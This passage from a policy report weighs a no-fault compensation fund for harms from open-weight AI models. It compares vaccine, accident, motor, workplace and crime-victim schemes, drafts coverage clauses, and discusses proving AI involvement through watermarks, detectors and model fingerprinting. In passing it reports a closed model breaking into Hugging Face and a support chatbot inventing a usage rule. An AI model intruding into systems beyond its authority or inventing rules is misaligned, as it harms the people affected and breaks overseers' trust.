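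That procedure protects the table from hasty changes, but it would be far too slow for AI because developers and hobbyists publish new models every day. A fund that approved models for coverage one by one would always be out of date, so it would probably have to define covered models by type.

People can claim under the VICP even if they did not receive the vaccine themselves. Someone who caught polio from a person who had received the oral vaccine can claim, a useful precedent for people harmed by a model they never ran. The programme excludes injuries from a contaminant or adulterant that someone deliberately added to a vaccine. The hobbyist in claim A did something similar by fine-tuning an image model to produce sexual images. If lawmakers applied that exclusion to AI, the woman in the images would receive no compensation.

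### COVID-19 vaccines and the weaker federal programme

Anyone injured by a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States has to seek compensation through the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). Congress created it in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and equipment used in declared public health emergencies. COVID-19 vaccines remain under it until the end of 2029.

She would have to apply within one year of the injection, even if she was diagnosed later. Her injury would have to be serious enough to warrant hospital treatment or cause a significant loss of function. Health department staff would decide the claim from documents, without a hearing or a judge. She could ask a separate panel to reconsider a refusal, but no court can review the outcome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025). COVID-19 vaccines had no injury table as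 of July 2026, when the law firm Epstein Becker Green reported that the department expected to propose one in November. Without a table, she would have to prove causation herself, to a higher standard than in the VICP.

The CICP pays medical costs that nobody else has covered, and lost income up to $50,000 a year. In the 2025 fiscal year, the lifetime limit on lost income was $448,575, except for people with a permanent disability. The worker's lost income over 35 weeks falls well below both limits, but she would get nothing for pain and would have to pay any lawyer herself. Only the death benefit, also up to $448,575, is more generous than the VICP's.

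US federal law protects manufacturers, distributors and health workers from every suit over a product covered by the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), except one for wilful misconduct. A CICP claimant therefore gives up more legal rights than a claimant under the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), and usually receives less compensation. KFF explains that Congress designed the CICP for smaller emergencies, in which companies might otherwise refuse to make the products, and not for years of routine vaccination. Both programmes are "no-fault", so an injured person can learn very little from that label about what a scheme is worth.

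### New Zealand's accident scheme

Since 1974, New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for almost every kind of accident. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), administers it under the Accident Compensation Act 2001. It covers people injured in the country, including visitors, whether they hurt themselves, someone else hurt them or nobody was to blame.

Suppose the worker lives in New Zealand, earns NZ$1,000 a week and falls off a ladder at home. The doctor who treats her sends the claim to ACC, usually after the first visit. She does not have to name anyone responsible. ACC checks only that she has a covered injury and that an accident caused it. The Act defines an accident mainly as a specific event in which an external force acts on the body, and it excludes most illness and ageing. ACC has 21 days to decide a straightforward claim but can extend this if it needs more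 information. If it misses its deadline, the law treats the claim as accepted. A missed deadline therefore counts against the scheme, whereas a slow VICP leaves the claimant to choose between waiting longer and suing.

ACC contributes to her treatment and rehabilitation. From the second week off work, it pays 80% of her earnings, up to a maximum well above her wage. She would therefore receive NZ$27,200 for the remaining 34 weeks. ACC does not compensate her for pain, but it pays a lump sum for permanent impairment above a set threshold. If ACC refuses the claim, she can ask for an independent review and then appeal to the District Court.

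In exchange, she cannot sue anyone for compensatory damages over the injury. This holds even if the ladder was defective or a neighbour knocked it over, and even if she never applies to ACC. Courts can still award exemplary damages to punish outrageous conduct, but rarely do. She can also sue over damaged property, because the scheme doesn't cover it.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) keeps separate accounts so that each broad group pays for its own injuries. Employers pay for injuries at work, and a levy on earnings pays for injuries that earners suffer elsewhere. Vehicle owners and drivers pay for injuries on the road. General taxation funds cover for people without earnings. Earners and taxpayers both fund a fifth account, which covers injuries caused by medical treatment.

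A New Zealander in the position of the patient in claim C would probably already be covered. ACC pays for an injury caused by a registered health professional's treatment unless the injury was a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment, and three weeks in hospital after an overdose should qualify. ACC would not need to ask whether an AI system had suggested the dose. Someone at home who took a single dangerous dose on a model's advice might also qualify, because swallowing something on a specific occasion can count as an accident. Months of slightly wrong doses would fit that definition less easily.

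The other three claimants would fare badly. The scheme does not cover the pensioner's savings or the firm's records. It covers mental injury only in a few situations, mainly when the injury follows a physical injury, a listed sexual crime or a sudden traumatic event at work. The woman in claim A would have to show that the fabricated images amounted to one of the listed crimes.

### No-fault motor insurance

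About a dozen American states apply the no-fault principle to road accidents through private insurers. After a crash, the worker would claim from her own insurer or from the insurer of the car she was in, whichever driver caused it. The insurer would pay her medical bills and part of her lost wages up to a limit ($50,000 for basic cover in New York). She could sue the other driver for pain and suffering only if her injury passed a threshold of seriousness. In Quebec, a public insurer compensates residents for bodily injury on the road, and the law bars all suits over such injuries. New York also has a body, financed by insurers, that compensates some victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A hit-and-run victim is in a similar position to the pensioner in claim D. The state can make motorists as a group pay for such victims because it registers their vehicles and requires them to buy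 insurance, but it has no register of people who download models.

### Workers' compensation

Under workers' compensation, the employer pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, usually through an insurer. In the United States, most of the rules are state law, so the details vary. If a shelf collapsed on a warehouse worker, she would report the injury to her employer, often within 30 days, and file a claim with a state agency. The insurer would then check whether the injury arose out of and in the course of her employment. It would not matter whether the employer had neglected the shelf or the worker had carelessly climbed it. Most states exclude injuries that workers deliberately inflict on themselves, and many exclude those caused by drunkenness.

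If the insurer accepts the claim, it pays for her medical care and typically for two-thirds of her lost wages, up to a state maximum. Over 35 weeks, the wage payments come to about $23,300. Most states impose a waiting period of a few days but cover those days if the absence is long. She might receive more for a permanent disability, but nothing for pain and suffering. If the insurer disputes the claim, an administrative judge at the state agency usually decides it, and either side can appeal.

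In return for workers' compensation, a worker gives up the right to sue her employer for negligence. Before workers' compensation laws, employers often defeated such suits by arguing that the worker had been careless, had accepted the risks of the job or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. She can usually still sue if the employer injured her deliberately or failed to buy the required insurance. Many states also keep a fund for employees of uninsured businesses. A similar fund could compensate patients harmed by an app whose maker has no money.

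She can still sue anyone else responsible, such as the manufacturer of the shelf. If she wins, the employer's insurer can usually recover its payments from the damages. Workers' compensation therefore shields the party that pays but not the maker of a dangerous product, whereas the VICP shields the maker directly. An AI scheme built like workers' compensation might make the clinic in claim C pay the patient at once, protect the clinic from a lawsuit, and leave the app's maker and the releaser open to a recovery action.

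A no-fault fund for openly released AI models would need a substitute for the employment relationship on which workers' compensation depends. An employment contract establishes who is covered, who must insure them and roughly when the cover applies. Independent contractors usually fall outside workers' compensation, and disputes over who counts as an employee are common. A business that deploys a model has a comparable relationship with its customers and patients, but whoever releases a model openly has no such relationship with people harmed by strangers' use of it.

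### What open models lack

The table sets out the main rules. The entries for motor insurance and workers' compensation describe the usual position in American states.

| Scheme | Trigger | Main exclusions | Lawsuits barred | Payer | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICP | Injury or death caused by a covered vaccine | Most injuries lasting six months or less; deliberate contamination | Most suits until the claimant has used the programme; design-defect suits after that | Trust fund financed by a tax on vaccines | Special master, with appeal to the courts |
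| CICP | Serious injury or death caused by a covered emergency product | Minor injuries; pain and suffering | All except wilful misconduct | Federal budget | Health department, with no appeal to a court |
| ACC | Personal injury by accident, including some treatment injuries | Most illness; property and financial loss; most mental injury without physical injury | Compensatory damages for covered injuries | ACC, from levies and taxes | ACC, with independent review and appeal to the courts |
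| No-fault motor insurance | Injury in a road accident | Vehicle damage; pain and suffering | Suits over pain and suffering below a threshold of seriousness | Motor insurer | Insurer, with arbitration or a court for disputes |
| Workers' compensation | Injury arising out of and in the course of employment | Self-inflicted injury; pain and suffering | Negligence suits against the employer | Employer or its insurer | Insurer, then a state agency, with appeal to the courts |

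Most claims under these schemes begin with an event that someone can recognise and date. A vaccination leaves a medical record that names the product. A fall, a crash or a collapsing shelf usually has witnesses or causes visible damage. Some schemes also cover diseases that develop slowly at work, but those claims are much harder to decide. The firm in claim B can date the break-in, and the pensioner in claim D can date the telephone call, but neither can easily tell whether an open-weight model was involved. ACC avoids this difficulty because it covers accidents in general, but a fund only for harm from open-weight models would face it in almost every claim.

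The schemes are also built around bodily injury. A doctor can examine the worker's shoulder, and the scheme can calculate much of her loss from her medical bills and wage slips. Of the four AI claims, only the patient's clearly fits this pattern. Lessons from these schemes apply fairly well to physical injuries from AI advice. They provide little guidance on what a fund should pay for a humiliating image, and almost no precedent for stolen savings or a company's lost data.

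Each scheme can also identify who will pay. A government can tax manufacturers on each dose sold, charge employers according to their payroll, and charge vehicle owners through registration. Open-weight models offer no comparable basis for a charge, since downloads are free and many releasers are hobbyists or foreign companies. A government could still use general taxes, as New Zealand does to cover injuries to people without earnings and the United States does for the CICP. That would give the fund a reliable source of money, but most taxpayers would have no control over how anyone builds or uses the models.

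## Choosing which harms and claimants to cover

A fund's coverage clause must specify which losses the fund pays for, which kinds of event qualify, who may claim, and which models count as openly released. These choices depend on one another. For example, a fund that covered psychological injury but excluded deliberate misuse would pay nothing to the woman in claim A.

### The type of loss

Bodily injury is the easiest loss to cover. A doctor can confirm it, bills and wage slips show much of its cost, and a new fund could copy rules from the older schemes. But a fund that covered only bodily injury might receive few claims. In a case that doctors at the University of Washington published in 2025, a 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT, replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide and spent three weeks in hospital. ChatGPT runs on closed models, and no injury from an open-weight model's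 advice seems to be as well documented, though doctors seldom have reason to ask which model a patient used.

Psychological injury can be just as disabling. The European Union's product liability directive covers it if it is medically recognised, but New Zealand's scheme mostly requires a physical injury first. The argument for New Zealand's rule is that depression has many causes, and a fund's staff would struggle to tell a chatbot's effect from that of an earlier illness. Requiring a diagnosis is a reasonable compromise, although it excludes people who suffer badly without becoming ill. The best-known case, the suicide behind *Garcia v. Character.AI*, again involved a company's own closed system.

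The evidence about open-weight models is clearest for sexual-image abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate images of child sexual abuse. Its analysts saw offenders advise one another against company-hosted services, where someone might trace them. The number of AI-generated videos it counted rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The count depends partly on where analysts look, according to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, but many more open-source video models also became available that year.

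Those figures concern children, but a hobbyist can fine-tune a model on photographs of an adult in the same way. A fund could pay a fixed sum for such images without requiring a diagnosis. A 2018 US law offers a partial precedent. It lets people choose a single payment from a public reserve if images of their childhood abuse feature in a federal trafficking conviction. The payment was originally set at $35,000 and is adjusted for inflation. A fund that did not require a conviction would have to guard against people generating images of themselves to make a claim.

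Covering financial loss could overwhelm a fund's budget, because fraud is common and losses vary widely. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, proposes starting with a pilot for AI agents that handle money, which would cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. Bank records would show the loss and its date. In one of Haykel's examples, from February 2025, OpenAI's Operator, a closed agent, spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. That loss would probably fall below any sensible minimum. The pilot would not help the pensioner in claim D either, because he authorised the payment himself.

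Britain already has a better remedy than a no-fault fund for victims of voice-cloning scams. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making domestic transfers, up to £85,000 a claim. Customers do not have to show that the fraudster used AI, which helps victims of voice cloning because they rarely learn which model produced the voice.

Lost data is harder to value than lost money. A fund could pay what it costs to restore the files, but to cover lost business it would have to estimate profits that the firm never made. At least one attack using an open-weight model is well documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that emails to government officials contained malware, known as LameHug, which used Qwen2.5-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files. A closed model carried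 out a more famous intrusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into Hugging Face and that an open-weight Chinese model had helped to contain it.

Harm to reputation is probably best left to the courts. A court can order a correction and hear both sides on whether a statement is true, whereas a fund would hear only the claimant's side. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over what its chatbot had said about him, and they settled within months. Meta built the chatbot on its open-weight Llama models but ran it on its own servers, so Starbuck knew whom to sue.

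### Malfunction, bad advice and deliberate misuse

If the fund covered only malfunctions, its staff would have to establish what the dosing app in claim C should have recommended before they could decide whether it had malfunctioned. That is close to proving a defect, which no-fault schemes exist to avoid. It would be simpler to ask whether the model's output or action caused the injury.

Coverage for bad advice needs some limit, since people can be harmed by following almost any advice. A narrow rule would cover advice only from a system that a business or professional supplied to give such advice. The patient in claim C would qualify, but someone at home who asked a university's model about a dose would not. A wide rule would cover both.

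A fund for bodily injury could reasonably pay careless claimants, as workers' compensation does, despite the objection to the wide rule that the person at home took a foolish risk. American negligence law can be severe about such risks. Haykel notes that in four states and the District of Columbia, claimants who are even 1% at fault recover nothing. The fund should be more cautious about copying the usual exclusion of self-inflicted injury, which would shut out families who blame a chatbot for a suicide.

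Claims A, B and D involve deliberate misuse. The vaccine and workplace schemes offer little guidance on it, and the vaccine programme excludes the nearest equivalent, deliberate contamination. There are good reasons to exclude misuse from an AI fund too. A fraudster without a voice model might still have telephoned the pensioner and imitated a police officer. A fund that covered misuse would therefore be insuring people against crime in general, but only when the criminal used a particular tool. It would also attract collusion, since two people could pose as victim and fraudster and share the money.

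A fund that excluded misuse would leave out the harm most characteristic of open-weight models and the people least likely to recover anything in court.

Motor insurance is a closer precedent than vaccine compensation. European Union law requires every member state to have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles. Germany's fund also pays when an insurer refuses to because the driver injured someone on purpose. So a scheme can cover the criminal use of a lawful product without becoming a general insurer against crime. However, someone harmed by the use of an AI model may not know that one was involved, unlike someone hit by a car.

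A fund could cover misuse that injures or sexually degrades a person and exclude misuse that causes only a loss of money or data. Governments already make a similar distinction when they compensate victims of violent crime.

### What governments already pay victims of crime

In Great Britain, victims of violent crime can receive public money without suing the attacker, even if the police never identify the attacker. The scheme paid more than £158 million in 2021–22, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme Review* (2023). It pays between £1,000 and £250,000 for an injury, depending on severity, and can add money for lost earnings and care, up to £500,000 in all. It is for people who cannot get compensation elsewhere.

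To qualify, a person must have suffered a physical or mental injury as the direct victim of a crime that involved physical contact or a threat of immediate violence. That rules out fraud and property crime, and almost certainly all four example claims. The Ministry of Justice has acknowledged that even victims of serious offences such as grooming are ineligible if there was no contact.

A public inquiry into child sexual abuse recommended extending the Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme to online abuse. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, supported an amendment to that effect, citing the inquiry's finding that the scheme overlooks harms such as the continuing fear that images remain online. The government left the scheme's scope unchanged, although 41 of 49 respondents to its consultation opposed doing so. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme Review*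 (2025) gave reasons that apply equally to an AI fund: claims about non-violent crimes would be more numerous and complex, evidence would be harder to obtain, and all other victims would wait longer. Extending the scheme only to abused children would also breach its principle of "universality", under which payment depends on the injury and not on the type of violent crime.

That principle applies only to violent crime. Someone who develops severe depression after an assault can claim, but usually not if the depression follows strangers circulating fabricated sexual images of her. A parliamentary committee recommended including victims of intimate-image abuse, and Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Injuries Compensation Debate* (2025) records a minister telling Parliament that she was considering it.

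In the United States each state runs its own programme. The federal government reimburses part of the cost, mainly from fines and penalties paid by federal offenders. These programmes typically pay for medical treatment, counselling, lost wages and funerals after other sources have paid. Many states cap the total in the tens of thousands of dollars; California's limit has long been $70,000. Victims usually have to report the crime to the police. Most programmes exclude stolen property and money lost to fraud, so the firm in claim B and the pensioner would generally receive nothing. The woman in claim A might get counselling in some states.

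Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have accepted compensating victims when the offender is unknown or cannot pay, but mostly for violent crime. An AI fund with broad coverage would give victims of AI-enabled fraud and computer crime access to compensation that most other victims of those crimes do not have.

### Users, bystanders and businesses

Bystanders have the strongest claim to compensation because they never chose to run the risk. Haykel uses this distinction in discussing liability shields, under which a developer might be immune from suits by users and businesses that adopted its system but remain liable to everyone else. A fund could likewise pay only bystanders.

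For open-weight models, that would exclude one of the people a fund could help most, the user injured after consulting a university's model at home. A better rule would cover users for bodily injury and exclude only those whose changes to the model contributed to their own harm. The patient in claim C counts as a bystander in any case, because the clinic chose the app.

Businesses have a weaker case for compensation. They can buy insurance, keep backups and spread a loss over their customers. Some of their losses also come from systems they chose to deploy. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, invented a rule against using several devices, and many customers cancelled their subscriptions. The model behind the chatbot is unknown, but even if it was open-weight, a public fund would have no good reason to cover a loss like this, because Cursor deployed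 the chatbot without adequate checks.

The firm in claim B did nothing comparable. An intruder attacked it, and a business with twelve employees may not survive losing its records. A wide clause could include businesses below a certain size if they had not deployed the model themselves. The size limit needs to be chosen carefully, because a fund that used the European Union's category of micro-enterprise, which means fewer than ten employees, would exclude this firm.

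### Which models count as openly released

A fund should define open release by whether the public can download the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI that also sets requirements for code and training data. Most "open" models would fail it, so if a fund used it, people harmed by those models would lose cover for a reason unrelated to their injuries.

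Model size is a poor test too. Özcan and colleagues observed that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A size threshold could help regulators identify models with dangerous capabilities, but small image and voice models can still cause the harms in claims A and D.

The fund has to cover modified versions, or claims A and C would fail at once. A new model trained on an open-weight model's answers is a less clear case, since it contains none of the original weights. A narrow rule would treat it as a separate model and cover it only if its own weights were public.

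The narrow and wide rules differ more over leaked weights. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted it for anyone to download. There is little reason to cover weights that the developer tried to keep restricted if a fund is meant to share the costs of a beneficial public release. But if it is meant to help people who have nobody to sue, those people are in the same position whether the weights were leaked or released deliberately.

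Some attackers also use open-weight models through a company's servers. The LameHug malware reached its model through a Hugging Face service, so the host could in principle have cut it off. Victims would seldom know where the model ran, so it seems more workable to cover harms from any model with downloadable weights than only those from copies that people run privately. The fund could then pursue a careless host afterwards.

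### Why pay only victims of open models?

Suppose two women find similar fabricated images of themselves online, one set made with an open-weight model and the other with ordinary photo-editing software. A fund for open-weight models would pay only the first woman, although their injuries are the same. It would also give every victim a reason to claim that an open model was used when nobody could check.

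Governments have had to defend distinctions like this before. Less than two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a fund for people injured and the families of those killed. Families bereaved by the Oklahoma City bombing six years earlier had received nothing similar. One justification was that Congress had also limited the airlines' liability, and people who accepted money from the fund generally gave up their right to sue.

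The same reasoning could support an AI fund. If a government exempts releasers from liability, it owes something to the people whose claims it has removed, while victims of closed models keep their right to sue. This argument supports compensating the person at home, who would have had a claim against a university without Europe's exemption for non-commercial software. It is a much weaker argument for compensating the pensioner, whose suit against the maker of a speech model would probably fail even without an exemption.

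Supporters can also point out that victims of open models often have no solvent defendant, whereas a closed service has a company behind it. But an ordinary forger may be just as anonymous or poor. Georgia Harrison, a British television personality, won £200,000 after a former partner shared a real video of her. The Women and Equalities Committee, in *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), told ministers that she had still not received the money and would have had to spend much of it on legal costs. If the lack of a solvent defendant justifies public compensation, it also justifies compensating victims like her, whose cases involve neither AI nor an unknown offender.

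The remaining reply is that everyone benefits from open release, so everyone should help the few people it injures. In one small example of the benefit, Hugging Face used an open-weight model against an intruder. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national GDPs, though that figure covers software in general. This argument can justify public money even when the releaser did nothing wrong. But closed models benefit the public too, and the argument applies only to harm that open release made more likely. It is hard to show that open release made voice fraud more likely, because a criminal could use a closed service or a human mimic instead. There is direct evidence for sexual images, because the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts saw offenders avoid hosted services for fear of being traced.

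A government could answer much of the objection by covering all harm from AI, though the woman whose images came from photo-editing software would still get nothing. Claimants would no longer have to show that a model was open, but many would still struggle to show that the wrongdoer used AI. The fund would also pay for injuries caused by rich companies' products unless it recovered the money from those companies.

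If a fund covers all personal injury, as New Zealand does for accidents, no one has to establish what technology was involved. But this means replacing much of a country's injury law to solve a small part of the problem, and it would still do little for anyone except the patient and the person at home.

A more modest alternative is to define cover by the injury, regardless of the tool used. Crime-victim schemes could include intimate-image abuse whether the pictures were real, edited or AI-generated, and banks could reimburse fraud victims as they do in Britain. For claims A and D, these reforms look fairer and easier to run than a special AI fund. The case for a special fund is stronger for bodily injury, particularly where the law exempts the releaser.

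### A narrow clause and a wide clause

A narrow coverage clause might read:

The fund pays people who are physically injured, and the families of people who are killed, by the output or action of an open-weight model or a modified version of one. It covers psychological injury only when that injury results from a physical one. The fund does not pay if somebody used the model to cause harm.

A wide one might read:

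The fund pays individuals and businesses if an open-weight model, or a modified version of one, contributed to their loss. Businesses qualify only if they have fewer than 50 employees and did not deploy the model. The fund covers death, physical injury, diagnosed psychological injury, sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown, and loss of money or data above a fixed minimum. It pays even if somebody used the model to cause harm, but it does not pay anyone who took part.

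Neither clause covers harm to reputation. How the fund would cope with a catastrophe depends on its finances, not on either clause. The example claims would fare as follows, assuming each claimant could prove what happened.

| Claim | Narrow clause | Wide clause |
|---|---|---|
| A: sexual images | Nothing, because there is no physical injury and the misuse was deliberate | A fixed sum, and more if she has a diagnosed illness |
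| B: destroyed records | Nothing, because the claimant is a business and lost only data | The cost of restoring the records, above the minimum |
| C: wrong dose | Compensation for the bleeding and its consequences | The same |
| D: cloned voice | Nothing, because he lost only money and the misuse was deliberate | His lost savings above the minimum, less anything his bank repays |

The narrow clause would matter most where the app's maker was bankrupt, or where someone had used a non-commercial model at home. Under the wide clause, the woman, the firm and the pensioner would each have to show that an unknown criminal had used an open-weight model. If a government wanted to add one harm to the narrow clause, the case for sexual images would be strongest. The government could compensate those victims regardless of which tool the offender had used, so that they would not have to prove the model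 was open-weight, which is the hardest part of a claim.

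## Deciding what a claimant must prove

Claimants to a no-fault fund don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they still have to prove causation. The patient in claim C, who bled after a dosing app recommended too much blood thinner, would have to show that the app's advice caused the bleeding. The two American vaccine programmes handle this requirement very differently. HRSA's *Data & Statistics*, a monthly report from the federal agency that helps run both, shows that 74% of decided claims filed with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) between 2006 and 2024 ended in compensation. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which handles COVID-19 vaccines, has found fewer than 2% of its decided claims eligible.

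### Two routes to a vaccine award

A VICP claimant has to show that a vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. The injury table makes this easier by presuming causation if a listed injury begins within a set time. The table's official definitions screen out many weak claims. To use the table, the warehouse worker with the injured shoulder must have had no earlier trouble with that shoulder. Her pain must have begun within 48 hours and stayed in the shoulder where she had the injection, and she must have no other condition that would explain it. She needs medical records to show this, but she doesn't have to explain how a flu vaccination injures a shoulder.

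Someone whose injury is not on the table, or began too late, has to prove causation in fact. The Congressional Research Service lists three things that such a claimant must provide, known as the Althen factors:

- a medical theory that connects the vaccination with the injury
- a coherent account of how the vaccination led to this particular injury
- a close relationship in time between the two

The Althen test is named after Margaret Althen, who developed a nervous system disorder after a tetanus vaccination. In 2005, a federal appeals court held that claimants like her could rely on circumstantial evidence and medical opinion, even if published research did not confirm their theory.

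The patient in claim C could probably meet a version of this test. Doctors know that too much blood thinner causes bleeding, the clinic's records would show that the nurse followed the app, and the bleeding began soon afterwards. The woman in claim A would fail on the second factor. She can show that somebody fabricated sexual images of her, but she cannot trace them to a model.

About 60% of the vaccine claims compensated from 2006 to 2024 (6,506 of 11,050) were settled without any finding that the vaccine caused the injury. The government conceded another 4,010, and special masters or judges decided the remaining 534 in the claimant's favour. HRSA explains that both sides settle to save time and money and to avoid the risk of losing. An AI fund could settle when the evidence about a model was thin, but its payments would then be a poor measure of how much harm open-weight models cause.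 It would also have no finding on causation to rely on if it later sued the app's maker to recover the money.

### Why the emergency programme refuses most claims

The CICP demands "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. An injury that merely follows a vaccination does not qualify. By 1 June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the programme had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004. It had found 149 eligible and paid 90 of them. Another 45 were waiting for a decision on the amount, and 14 claimants had no expenses that the programme covers. It had denied 7,855 claims, for these reasons:

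| Reason for denial | Claims | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant did not submit the required medical records | 3,081 | 39% |
| Claimant missed the filing deadline | 2,673 | 34% |
| Evidence fell short, or there was no covered injury | 1,682 | 21% |
| Product not covered or not specified | 419 | 5% |

Almost four-fifths of the denials therefore came before anyone weighed the evidence on causation. The standard of proof still appears severe for the claims that got that far, since only 149 of 1,831 (8%) succeeded. But some of the others failed because the claimant had no covered injury, and they would have failed under any standard of proof. The CICP also doesn't pay for lawyers, so it probably receives more weak claims than the VICP, where a lawyer has often looked at the case first.

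An injury table might help claimants succeed. HRSA's *CICP Fact Sheet* lists tables for smallpox and pandemic influenza products but none for COVID-19. Among claims whose evidence was assessed, 7% of those for COVID-19 products succeeded, compared with about 15% of those for other products. The non-COVID group contains only 265 claims and covers very different products, so the tables may not explain the gap.

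An AI fund could prevent many such refusals without weakening its standard of proof. It could collect medical records itself, with the claimant's permission, and count the deadline from the day the claimant discovered the harm. The CICP allows one year from the injection. Under a similar rule, the woman in claim A would be too late if the images had circulated for a year before a friend recognised her.

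### Was AI involved?

Vaccine claimants seldom have to prove that a vaccine was given, but an AI claimant might have to prove that someone used AI, that the model was open-weight, and that the harm would not have happened otherwise.

Lawyers have worried more about the difficulty of explaining what went wrong inside an AI system. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) works through hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. It argues that an expert could struggle to prove fault or a defect even with the defendant's documents, training data and logs, because of features such as opacity and unpredictability. It also notes that other scholars have proposed presumptions as a remedy. A no-fault fund avoids much of this problem because a claim depends on which dose the app recommended and what that dose did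 to the patient, not on why the model recommended it.

In claim C, the clinic and the app's maker should both have records of the advice. When a model runs on a private computer, any records it leaves are on that computer. LM Studio saves conversations as files, and some popular image programs write the prompt, the settings and an identifier for the model into every picture. Police who seized the hobbyist's computer might learn everything they needed. The woman has only the pictures, and social media sites usually remove the embedded data from uploaded files.

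A person at home who follows a university model's advice would have difficulty proving a claim because they hold all the evidence and could have forged it. Anyone can edit a saved conversation, or question a downloaded model repeatedly until it gives a dangerous answer. Investigators could put the same question to the same model, but they would learn only that it could give that answer. The doctors who treated the man poisoned by sodium bromide had this problem even with ChatGPT, a closed model. They never saw his conversation, and when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide.

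Watermarks, the hidden marks that some developers add to a model's output, give a claimant limited help. If a company marks everything its service produces, a mark is good evidence that a picture came from that service. With open weights, marking is often a separate step in the code, and users of the image model Stable Diffusion could switch it off by deleting a line. Developers can instead train a mark into the weights, but Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in 2025 that existing methods for language models did not reliably survive later changes such as fine-tuning. The same year, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo showed that a program could remove watermarks from images without knowing how they worked. A fund can therefore accept a watermark as evidence for a claim but should not count a missing one against the claimant.

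Detectors look for signs of AI in the output itself, whether or not anyone marked it. They have done much worse on real cases than in laboratories. In 2025 Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic analysts. The woman in claim A may not need a detector to prove fabrication, because she has the holiday photographs that the images were made from. But the photographs can't show whether the hobbyist used AI or ordinary editing software. The pensioner in claim D probably has no recording of the call to analyse.

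The firm in claim B has its network logs. An agent may work faster than a person, but so does an ordinary attack script, so fast activity in the logs doesn't show that an agent was used. Ukraine's response team could identify the model behind the LameHug malware because the malware sent its requests to a hosted service. If an intruder runs the model on their own computer, there are no such requests to trace.

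### Which model was it?

Researchers trace a model's origin by fingerprinting, which compares two models' weights, internal activity or answers to judge whether one derives from the other. An investigator therefore needs the suspect model, or at least a way to query it. A fund could fingerprint the model inside the dosing app, but it could not identify a model this way from only a picture or a telephone call. Fingerprinting cannot help the woman or the pensioner until the police find the computer that ran the model.

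Fine-tuning does not always hide a model's origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several fingerprinting methods on language models that users had fine-tuned, trimmed, compressed or merged. Two methods that rely on the models' parameters showed clear drops in similarity for some fine-tuned models. Another method, TrFP, gave a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in the test.

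Deliberate tampering is harder to overcome. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model by how it refuses harmful requests. The method identified derivatives with high accuracy in a test of 76, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. Criminals have the most reason to break that training, so the method would probably work better on the app in claim C than on the intruder's agent in claim B.

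The margins can also be too narrow to settle a disputed claim. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tested 32 open-weight language models. Five of these were "distillations", existing models that a developer had trained further on the answers of a stronger one, DeepSeek's R1. The method ranked the correct original first for only one of the five and second for the other four, an average rank of 1.8. Compressing a model to four bits per number, as home users often do to fit it on their machines, reduced its similarity to its own original to between 0.82 and 0.85. Two different models in the comparison pool scored as high as 0.81. Wu and colleagues also found that models trained separately on identical data resembled each other slightly more than models fine-tuned from the same original, so a high score may reflect shared training data rather than descent.

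Releasers could make identification easier by planting a fingerprint in a model before they publish it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes fingerprints that an investigator can check through a model's answers, without access to its weights, and tests them against fine-tuning, merging and compression. Fingerprints would not help with models already downloaded. The image and voice models behind claims A and D would also need their own methods, since this research concerns language models.

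A fund could manage with less precision than a court, which needs to know whose model caused the harm. The fund would need to know only that the public could download the model or the original it was derived from. If the evidence pointed to either of two open-weight models, the fund could pay the patient without deciding between them. It would need to identify the exact model only if it brought a recovery action against the releaser.

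### Would the harm have happened anyway?

For claim C this is a medical question, because people on the correct dose of a blood thinner sometimes bleed too. A blood test on arrival at hospital could show whether the patient had too much of the drug in their body. The fund would also have to consider whether the nurse would have chosen a safer dose without the app, which seems likely if the usual reference book gave one.

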